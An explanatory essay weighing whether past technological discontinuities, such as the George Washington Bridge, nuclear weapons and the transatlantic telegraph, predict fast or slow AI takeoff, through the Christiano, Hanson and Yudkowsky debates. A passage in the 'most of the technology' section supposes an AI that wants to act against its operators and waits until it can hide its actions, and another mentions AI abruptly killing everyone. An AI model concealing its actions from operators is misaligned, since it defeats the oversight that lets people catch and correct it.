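# Are Past Jumps in Technology a Guide to Whether AI Will Jump?

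## What a technological discontinuity is and how often one has been found

Technologies tend to improve fairly steadily, but occasionally a single advance lands far above the trend. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) care how often this happens because they disagree about how AI will reach and pass human ability. Gradual improvement would give governments, companies and safety researchers weaker systems to learn from first, while one large leap might not. Since nobody can observe that transition beforehand, some researchers have counted the leaps in other technologies. If ships, bridges, explosives and aircraft rarely leapt ahead of trend, can we infer that AI will not?

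This debate mostly draws on a count of technological discontinuities by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal, Daniel Kokotajlo and others worked on the count from 2015 to 2020 and described it in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). They define a technological discontinuity as a single advance that puts some metric, such as speed, height or temperature, well above the level predicted by its past trend. They measure its size by how many years earlier the advance came than that trend predicted.

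### Measuring a jump: the George Washington Bridge

Bridges are a convenient example because the metric, the longest span between two neighbouring supports, is simple. Korzekwa (2020) reports in *Description vs simulated prediction* that the record for suspension bridges rose from 176 metres to 564 metres between 1826 and 1929, an average of about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge opened between New York City and New Jersey with a main span of 1,067 metres, raising the record by 503 metres in two years.

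At the old pace (3.77 metres a year before rounding), an increase of 503 metres would have taken a little over 133 years. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves about 132, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*. A forecaster who extended the old trend in 1929 would have expected that increase in about 2063.

AI Impacts subtracts the progress that the trend already implied, so a record that stays flat for a century and then catches up with the trend in one jump does not count as a discontinuity.

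Measuring jumps in years of progress makes it possible to compare metres of bridge with degrees of temperature, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed earlier trend. The figure of 132 years assumes that spans grew by a fixed number of metres each year. If they instead grew by a fixed percentage, the same records of 1826 and 1929 imply growth of about 1.1% a year, and the bridge was only about 54 years early. Proportional growth is a reasonable assumption, since ASCE's *George Washington Bridge* itself describes the span as virtually double that of its largest predecessor.

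The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, is a more extreme case. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

The findings for bridges also depend on judgement. AI Impacts found eight discontinuities of more than ten years in the history of the longest span, but which jumps qualified and how large they were depended on the choice of earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, regarded only the George Washington Bridge as clearly out of line with what came before.

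### How AI Impacts built its record

The group started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and a cash bounty, and the researchers found others by searching for images of graphs with abrupt shapes. They then looked for metrics with usable historical data. A tip about cotton gins, which remove seeds from cotton fibre, might lead to pounds of cotton per worker per day, the cost of ginning, or both. They passed over metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They left around fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched.

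At each data point, the researchers treated the trend up to then as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly had another shape. If an upward curve left them unsure, they leaned towards exponential. They calculated the rate of progress as the average between the first and last points of the stretch of history they judged relevant. They did not reset the expected rate after a single jump, but generally did after two in a row.

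A discontinuity is moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it equals at least 100 years. Either kind is called robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it. This label is needed because sparse or noisy data can show a gap of several centuries that isn't surprising.

### What the count found

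Grace's report gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 in its summary. The investigation's main page also gives 38, and the percentages are based on that figure. In those trends the researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. These came from 63 events, since one event can cause discontinuities in several metrics. Ten events produced large robust discontinuities. Another five, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. The remaining 48 departed from the researchers' best guess at the trend by at least ten years, often by more than a hundred, but the trend was too unclear for the departure to mean much.

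These are the ten, with sizes from AI Impacts' case studies:

| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
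| Paris Gun (German artillery) | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
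| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust discontinuity, and 53% contained a discontinuity of some kind. The rate per year of history is far lower. Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She expected errors in the details, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

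A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it made the list. Penicillin, whose main early uses included treating syphilis, produced no discontinuity in American deaths from the disease. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are dubious. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, showed no discontinuity of ten years or more.

A large jump in a record can come from gradual progress in the underlying technology. Aeroplanes had grown steadily faster since 1903 without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When their range reached the width of the ocean in 1919, the record jumped by about sixteen years' worth of gradual improvement. Grace notes that the 1957 missile followed a similar course, and that someone who plotted rocket speeds beforehand could plausibly have predicted the jump.

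Korzekwa raises a related difficulty with the second telegraph cable. By the standard calculation, it was more than 1,300 years ahead of the trend, even though an earlier cable had worked, badly, for about a month in 1858. An informed observer in the 1860s would have asked how soon someone would pay for another cable and get it working properly, and would hardly have extrapolated from the speeds of ships. The investigation mostly measures how far each metric departed from its trend, which is easier to establish than how wrong a sensible forecaster at the time would have been.

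### Why 32% is not the frequency of jumps in technology

AI Impacts chose these trends because someone suspected a jump in them. Its researchers repeatedly caution that the cases are probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities, so the 32% is at best a loose upper limit for an arbitrary trend. They wanted to learn how easily they could find large discontinuities and in what circumstances these arise, not to estimate how common they are in technology generally. They also studied certain trends for only part of their history and may have missed some jumps, which could make the figure too low.

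*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by Nuño Sempere, provides a rough check on AI Impacts' figure of 32%. It covers 50 technologies that he regarded as a roughly random selection, and puts the share with a "big" discontinuity between 8% (4 of 50) and 24% (12 of 50). His test was quicker and looser than AI Impacts', so the two results are not exactly comparable, but even his upper figure is below 32%, as one would expect if the way AI Impacts selected its cases had raised its figure.

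### Base rates, reference classes and priors

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a chosen class of past cases, called the reference class. A prior is the probability one gives the event before considering evidence specific to the case at hand. AI Impacts intended the base rate of past discontinuities to serve as a prior for AI, and evidence about AI would then raise or lower the estimate. For instance, if past jumps turned out to cluster in the conditions that people cite as reasons to expect a jump in AI, that would be a reason to raise it.

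The problem is that any one case belongs to many classes with different rates of discontinuity. In AI Impacts' data, there was a discontinuity of some kind in 13 of 16 trends (81%) for "product features", meaning desirable traits of usable things, such as the size of a ship. The figure was 4 of 8 (50%) for "technical features", such as the intensity of a light source, 2 of 6 (33%) for measures closer to the whole point of a product, such as cotton ginned per person per day, and 1 of 8 (13%) for trends of other kinds.

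The rate that applies to the best AI system's score on a test of ability depends on how the score is classified. The rate is 53% if the score is treated as a technological trend, 50% if it is treated as a technical feature, and 33% if it is treated as a measure of a product's performance. None of these descriptions is plainly wrong. A narrower class contains examples more like the AI case, but fewer of them, and a rate based on six trends would shift by 17 percentage points if one of them had gone differently. People also disagree about who should choose the class.

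### Takeoff, slow and fast

Much of the argument about AI concerns "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or begins to transform the economy. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

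Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses world output instead. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise takeoff is fast, meaning that the most powerful systems arrive before weaker ones have transformed the economy. Even a slow takeoff would be rapid by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% takes more than 23 years to double. Bostrom would class a four-year takeoff as moderate.

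The test covers very different versions of fast takeoff. In the written debate Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano described fast takeoff as annual growth going from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who expects fast takeoff, said this was not his view. He expected growth to stay near 5% until AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth.

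World output is also an indirect measure of what AI can do. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI could develop gradually but barely affect the economy until it was close to transforming it. Gradual development would then fail Christiano's test. A reply to the post works through a simple case. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4 in units of human output. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced 1/81 as much as people did, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those years, and ordinary growth in human output closes the small gap. The four-year doubling is therefore complete before the one-year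 doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test.

If AI output quadruples each year, the growth counts as fast instead of slow. The first one-year doubling of total output, from 1.5 to 3, begins when AI produces half as much as people. Over the previous four years, the total rose by only about half. In this model, the boundary between slow and fast is near a tripling of AI output every year, which few people would call slow in any other setting.

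### A jump, a high speed and a near date

Continuous progress, meaning progress without a discontinuity, can be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. Book production in Western Europe is a historical example. Its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press, yet Grace found that the jump at that moment was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

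A jump can also be followed by little further progress. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. More often, a jump came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace offered this as a quick observation that still needed checking. If it holds, a discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterward.

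When AI will reach a given level is a separate question. The date depends on how far away that level is and how quickly the trend is climbing, so a smooth trend could reach it next year, while one that jumps ahead by a century's worth of progress could still take decades. Predicting the date also requires knowing which level matters. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that extending a steady line by a year or two often works reasonably well, but that it is harder to know what height on the graph corresponds to an important change in the world.

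## The case that AI should progress like other technologies

On 24 February 2018, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Paul Christiano each published their reasons for doubting that AI will leap ahead of its trend. Grace explained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that the evidence on this question often existed only in personal conversations, and that she wanted to collect the arguments for a leap in writing. The economist Robin Hanson had defended a similar position against Eliezer Yudkowsky ten years earlier. Their cases differ, but all three start from how people have usually developed technology and ask why AI should be an exception.

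### Is the difference peculiar to AI?

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts first asks how often technologies jump in general, setting aside anything it knows about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The group then considers how AGI might be exceptional.

Its starting probability in 2018 was very low because the group had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years on measures that people naturally want to improve. The finished 2020 investigation found 88, so the starting probability should now be higher, but the reasoning in the second step is the same.

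For each feature said to set AI apart, AI Impacts asks whether other technologies share it. If they do, and the feature causes jumps, those technologies should have jumped too. One such feature is that AI is easy to copy. The first AGI might need years of research, but its makers could then produce a great many copies with little further effort, so the world's total intelligence would seem to leap almost at once.

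AI Impacts replies that nearly every product takes much more work to develop than to reproduce, and that software is especially easy to copy. When a company writes a better audio player, the new player can soon be running on many machines. This causes no great jump, because those machines already have a player that is only slightly worse, which is also why people switch gradually. Copying would have a dramatic effect if someone invented AGI while all other software was far inferior, but then the quality of the software would have jumped before anyone copied it. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump but probably can't cause one.

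A little arithmetic shows how far this kind of reasoning can go. Suppose that 10% of technologies jump and that half of all technologies are cheap to copy. Even if every jump happened in a technology that was cheap to copy, only a fifth of those technologies would have jumped. In general, the chance of a jump given some feature can't exceed the overall rate of jumps divided by the share of technologies with the feature:

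P(jump | feature) ≤ P(jump) / P(feature)

This is a tight limit for a common feature but no limit at all for a rare one. If only one technology in ten had a feature, all the technologies with that feature could have jumped without pushing the overall rate above 10%. History therefore counts heavily against the argument from copying, but it can't rule out a jump caused by something new with AI.

In those cases AI Impacts asks for a positive reason to expect a jump. For example, some people suspect that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, and that finding it would bring enormous progress in a single step. The group replies that many past inventions were simple, yet jumps are still rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than its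 research had suggested.

AI Impacts discusses nine other proposed differences. Two are about biology: humans accomplish far more than other apes after a short period of separate evolution, and a modest difference in brain size may be the reason. Another is that AI could improve itself, but AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. Developers might also need so much computing power to find and train an AGI that they could immediately run vast numbers of them. AGI might start at a high level on some new measure, or it might be far better than people at some skills by the time it was adequate at the rest. Its value might leap when it passed some threshold of ability, particularly when it began to outcompete people. The last argument is that a jump has already happened with AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games using one method.

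The group found these arguments "uncompelling, but not decisively so". It had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity. Grace added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the subject gave substantial probability to a sudden local takeoff.

Rejecting the arguments one at a time also overlooks their combined probability. If each of the eleven had an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 43%. The true figure should be lower, because several of the arguments are variants of each other. Still, someone could find all of them weak and reasonably put the probability of a jump in AI well above the rate for technology in general.

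### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, relies less on counting past jumps. His argument has three premises, which need different kinds of support:

1. It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. This is a generalisation from history.
2. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI, so someone will build the slightly worse version first. This needs only the ordinary economics of people pursuing something valuable.
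3. A slightly worse AI would be worth nearly as much, producing almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power. This too is a claim about economics, since no past technology can settle what such an AI would be worth.

If all three are true, weaker AI will have transformed the world before the most powerful AI arrives. Christiano expected AI capable of producing 50% annual growth to come years before AI capable of producing 100%. That would make takeoff slow by his test. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

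The first premise, the historical one, has usually held, and Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows that the first premise can hold while the third fails. Slightly worse aeroplanes came first, but one with nine-tenths of the necessary range was worthless for that crossing. Christiano's argument therefore requires the value of AI to be spread over many uses with different requirements, so that a system too weak for one is already good enough for others.

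One reason to expect AI to progress like other technologies is that people can make up for what a weaker AI lacks. In a discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a reply evidently written by Christiano said that people and AI would produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, and that even a modest effect of this kind would slow takeoff significantly. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that one source of this effect, the difference in the length of task that people and AI can handle, would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow.

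Another participant thought this effect would be small enough to ignore, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI did 90% of a job instantly and a person did the remaining 10% at the usual speed, the job would take a tenth of the time. At 99%, it would take a hundredth. The human limit would disappear only when AI did everything, so the largest gain in speed would come at the end. This is a serious objection to the idea that a slightly worse AI is nearly as good. But doing most of the world's work ten times faster would already transform the economy, which is all Christiano's conclusion requires.

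Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are in some sense a slightly worse version of us, yet they have no science or industry. If AI developed in the same way, systems just short of human level might be nearly useless.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology. Traits under selection can change slowly while other traits change very quickly. Similarly, features of human technology that nobody is trying to improve can change rapidly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the point with a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales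 would leap once it created one, but only because it had neglected an obvious improvement for years. Companies competing to sell AI are unlikely to neglect such improvements.

This reply gives a reason why the chimpanzee case might be misleading, but it doesn't show how the usefulness of AI will vary with its ability. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this point. Yudkowsky held that a system could contain 95% of the necessary technology and have almost none of the effect.

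According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave fast takeoff about one chance in three. He meant his test for fast takeoff to require a more abrupt acceleration than any in history. But AI Impacts found two earlier cases that met the test in one set of estimates of world output. Both were from around the time of the agricultural revolution, and in each, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction but was somewhat sceptical of the numbers, which seem to depend on guesses about population and an assumption that output per person was roughly constant.

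He later raised his estimate of the chance of fast takeoff to 40–50% in the reply in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, with almost all of that probability on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He put the chance that AI leaps ahead with little warning below 10%. So he had become less sure that AI would pass his particular economic test, but more confident that useful weaker systems would come first.

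### Many small innovations, widely shared

Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He debated this with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* recounts. Hanson thought different people would invent and improve different technologies over decades or longer, and each invention would help others make the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Together, these inventions would transform the world without any single moment at which it happened.

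Their dispute is largely about "foom", their name for a sudden intelligence explosion within one project. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson describes the scenario. A small team and its AI start with tiny resources by world standards. They find a major innovation in the system's architecture, by which he means any discrete change with big consequences. This improves the system so much that it and the team can quickly find several more innovations, each of which improves the system further.

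For a single innovation to cause foom, it would have to be very large. It would also have to improve the system's abilities broadly, since a better method for one narrow task wouldn't help much with designing AI, and other projects would have to be unable to copy it for some time. Hanson wrote in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that very uneven advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are "each quite rare". If he is right and the three are independent, foom would be extremely unlikely. If each had a 10% chance, for instance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand.

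The three conditions may well not be independent. A commenter on the piece points out that an AI able to improve itself would probably make both large advances and broad ones. If all three conditions always occurred together, the combined chance would be 10% instead of 0.1%. Hanson's case therefore depends heavily on whether the ordinary causes of progress in AI are separate, and the rarity of each condition in other technologies doesn't show whether they are.

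The smoothness of economic growth is part of Hanson's evidence. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his explanation that the economy's doubling time has been fairly steady because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. Averaging would produce this steadiness. If a year's progress is the sum of many independent innovations, and the standard deviation of their sizes is about equal to their average size, the relative variation in the total is roughly one divided by the square root of their number. That is about 1% for 10,000 innovations and 50% for four.

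Economic history is limited evidence for the same reason. British output followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution, but this could have happened even if many of the individual inventions were large jumps in their own fields, because total output averages over all of them. Hanson can apply the lesson to AI only if AI's progress, like an economy's, is divided among a great many contributions. If a few ideas account for most of it, averaging won't make it smooth.

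Hanson's gradualism is compatible with enormous change. He thinks that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries that lasts about a decade, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, meaning software copies of human brains, which he discussed in his 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom" (in the collection by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues). That forecast looks less likely now because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. But his argument about small innovations doesn't depend on it, and Christiano defends gradual progress while rejecting many of Hanson's more detailed claims, which he considers a distraction from the main argument.

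Hanson and Christiano also draw different practical conclusions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was too early to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, because people would understand the problem better later. In *Foom update* (2022), he compared such early work to trying to work out in the year 1000 how to control cars or international courts. He accepts that a local explosion in the near future would be a good reason to start earlier. Christiano thinks that even a slow takeoff might last only a few years, and that people could easily handle it badly if they don't prepare in advance.

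### What AI must have in common with other technologies

The reason technologies usually improve smoothly matters to all three arguments. A measure that nobody is trying to improve could jump if one rich person took an interest. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns. Long runs of steady improvement tend to occur where many people want more of something, already have a version that partly works, and can profit from making it a bit better.

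Much of this applies to AI. Companies compete to sell it, and people already use imperfect versions. It is harder to show that the abilities that matter most improve along with those that companies are working on. If an AI's ability to do research or gain power depended on a skill that added little commercial value until it was nearly complete, developers could improve their products steadily for years and still be surprised by a jump in that ability.

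Hanson's argument also requires that AI developers, like developers of other technologies, learn from each other quickly enough to prevent one project from getting far ahead. Christiano's argument doesn't require this, because a single company could make all the important discoveries and still produce a slow takeoff if it released useful systems along the way and each was only somewhat better than the last.

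## The case that other technologies are the wrong comparison

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" and then debated him online. He objected mainly to the essay's method, which is to take the reasons to expect a jump one at a time, show how each might fail, and default to smooth progress every time. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined an opposite essay that assumed fast takeoff and criticized the arguments for a slow one. Each essay's conclusion would depend mostly on what it assumed at the start.

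Yudkowsky also thinks the assumption of smooth progress comes from certain manufacturing industries, such as semiconductors, which have many rivals, huge budgets and a stream of small innovations that together improve the product by perhaps 10% a year. He accepts that these industries progress smoothly but denies that they are typical of major advances in technology, which he thinks often happen where too few people are investing for their efforts to overlap. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all spending on ways to travel, as the first nuclear pile was of military research. Similarly, a trillion dollars could be going into AI while the decisive system comes from a small project outside the main effort.

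This complaint applies better to the 2018 essay than to the gradualist case as a whole. AI Impacts' later count uses an explicit list of trends that goes well beyond manufactured goods. Most of its ten large robust discontinuities came from single big projects, several of them military, and few came from crowded industries. That fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that smooth progress depends on a crowded field, but it fits Christiano's forecast equally well, because he expects the race to build powerful AI to be crowded.

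Yudkowsky replied that having many groups work on a technology prevents jumps only if they are pursuing the right approach. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for facts that someone could discover but few people yet know. Christiano's view implies that there are no secrets about how to build powerful AI, since many well-funded groups would already be pursuing every promising route. Yudkowsky thought this might turn out to be true, but that anyone who claimed to know it in advance would need a strong argument.

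### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky mainly objects to Christiano's inference that a slightly worse AI would have slightly smaller effects. He holds that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. Technology produces ability, and ability produces effects in the world, but either relationship can be far from proportional. AlphaGo, for instance, broke the trend in Go-playing ability with little new technology.

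The second conversion can be uneven because the world contains thresholds. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes. If it can hide 95% of what its actions mean, it will probably get caught, so it does nothing, but a slightly more capable AI that can hide everything can act. He adds that regulation may block the economic effects of weaker systems, and that AI might improve itself.

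If a job has twenty steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of its jobs. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a steep rise in finished jobs. But the rise still passes through intermediate success rates, and a system that finishes a third of its jobs may already be worth a lot of money. For a true jump in impact, an attempt has to be worth almost nothing until success is nearly certain, as it is for the AI hiding from its operators.

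Christiano answered that he had no strong view about precursors "containing 90% of the technology". His claim was that earlier systems could already do practically the same thing as the decisive system. A counterexample would therefore have to be a system with a large effect that no earlier system came close to having, not just one with an ingredient that earlier systems lacked.

### The pile, the Flyer and Bitcoin

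Yudkowsky offers several inventions as counterexamples. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes the first in detail. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started a nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms if they don't escape first. Each new layer of bricks kept more neutrons inside the pile. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team inserted neutron-absorbing rods before adding the last layer. They pulled one rod out six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and settled. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches. This time the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

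This pile did have a slightly worse precursor, the same pile an hour earlier, but Yudkowsky argues that such a precursor gives no useful warning.

Whether the pile jumped depends on the measure. The neutron level doubled fourteen times, growing about 16,000-fold, but it followed a smooth curve. The number of self-sustaining reactions people had built went from zero to one. AI Impacts leaves such events out of its count because every measure that starts at zero has one. Useful power didn't jump, since the pile was far too weak to run anything. The large discontinuity came with the bomb less than three years later. Fission is good evidence for Yudkowsky, but mainly because of the bomb, which Christiano had already accepted as an exception.

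Fermi could predict the pile's threshold almost to the layer because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky points out that we have no comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine, so AI might cross a similar threshold without warning.

The Wright Flyer is a weaker case. Yudkowsky says that the brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. That is true, because they were gliders, but they stayed up and could be steered, and one flew more than 600 feet in 1902. Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered aircraft had flown over half a mile in 1896. The Flyer's best flight in December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. It was the first machine to combine an engine, a pilot and adequate control, but it set no great distance record and had little immediate effect on how people travelled.

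AI Impacts argues that this is to be expected. If the first example of a new technology mattered greatly, some broader measure that people already cared about, such as the speed of travel or the ability to make a profit, should have jumped too. For aircraft, that jump came sixteen years later, with flights across the Atlantic, after a long and very public period of improvement. The Flyer supports Yudkowsky's view that inventions can come from outside the main stream of investment, but not the idea that they affect the world at once.

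Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central issuer, began operating in January 2009. Yudkowsky points out that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and carried 10% as many transactions. Bitcoin drew on earlier work, including b-money, a proposed currency, and Hashcash, a system that made computers prove they had done some work, but neither became widely used as money. An earlier digital currency, e-gold, depended on a single company, and the authorities could stop it.

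Yet Bitcoin's use started close to zero. In its best-known early purchase, in May 2010, someone paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Bitcoin took about twelve years to reach a total value of a trillion dollars. The slightly worse predecessor of trillion-dollar Bitcoin was Bitcoin itself when it was worth a tenth as much. The same is true of Amazon, another of Yudkowsky's examples. No earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, but Amazon itself was once worth a tenth as much.

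A defender of Yudkowsky could say that Bitcoin grew slowly because people had to adopt it, whereas the owners of a working AI might only have to buy hardware. Yudkowsky describes someone who assembles the pieces of a general intelligence and then makes it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many processors. This shifts the disagreement to a more useful question. Christiano said in the debate that the key question for a discontinuity is whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a really big deal, and he thought they usually build it somewhat before. The Wright Flyer and Bitcoin fit that pattern, but the atomic bomb doesn't.

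These cases can't show how often each pattern occurs, because Yudkowsky chose them for their suddenness. He acknowledged that his impression of technological history might come from "a selective focus of history on the more interesting cases".

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky puts more weight on human evolution than on any invention. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, and the human brain looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with adjustments. Our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, but the same brains can also design nuclear power stations.

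As the last section explained, Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology. AI Impacts agrees, arguing that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it is quite unclear whether early humans were far ahead of their relatives by that standard. It adds that if someone had selected for the things humans now do well, this would probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that did those things somewhat worse than we do.

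Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look different when developers aim directly at generality, and that the first general AI may well be weaker than a human. But he thinks the human case is still relevant. Natural selection adds few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must produce them. This is true whatever evolution was selecting for, because it is a fact about which designs are possible.

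I think both replies succeed, because they answer different questions.

 

Human evolution shows that a small change to a mind can hugely increase what it achieves. It doesn't show that AI developers will find such a change before they find a more gradual path, and Yudkowsky concedes that a different technology might offer one. Christiano's argument requires a gradual path to exist, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that either.

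Richard Ngo tried to narrow this down in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asks whether monkeys bred for progress towards a technological civilisation would advance much more steadily than our ancestors did. Christiano's reply implies that they would. Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

He focused on culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, and assigned probabilities to three explanations for why other animals have so little of it. Culture may be nearly useless until an animal's other skills are good enough (40%). Evolution may have neglected it because language and teaching need several participants, while selection acts mainly on individuals (45%). Or the necessary skills may be hard to evolve (15%). Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano's view.

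Ngo bases his case for a natural threshold on how skills pass from one animal to the next. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill survives for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, counting the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase how long a skill lasts. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to teach than others, as catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. The number of skills a species can pass on might therefore grow gradually, even if each skill crosses its own threshold abruptly. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive.

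He gave 50% to the claim that selection for culture would have made human progress much less abrupt, and 30% to the claim that AI developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. Another commenter pointed out that if Christiano's reply needs both claims, and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. He said the discussion was by then several levels removed from the original question and had left out most of what mattered.

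Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the comments. He gave the example of someone who studies physics for years, then takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually quickly. Their algebra seems to jump only because they had been working on something else. Shah thinks human culture jumped because evolution had likewise been selecting for other things, and that developers who judge AI by its usefulness would see steady gains even if they were no cleverer than evolution. Ngo worried that developers may look in the wrong direction for long periods, so that when they find a good idea, they can apply years of unused computing power to it.

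In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope goes further and rejects the inference. The argument he opposes starts from the fact that evolution slowly built human learning, and humans then gained abilities through learning far faster than evolution could add them. It concludes that AI training may likewise produce a system that gains abilities faster than training can add them. One difference is that genes carry almost nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, so before culture, most of that knowledge died with the animal. AI training stores what is learned in the network, which developers can copy, and much of the training material is already human culture. If the human leap came mainly from becoming able to keep knowledge across generations, there is no reason to expect AI to repeat it.

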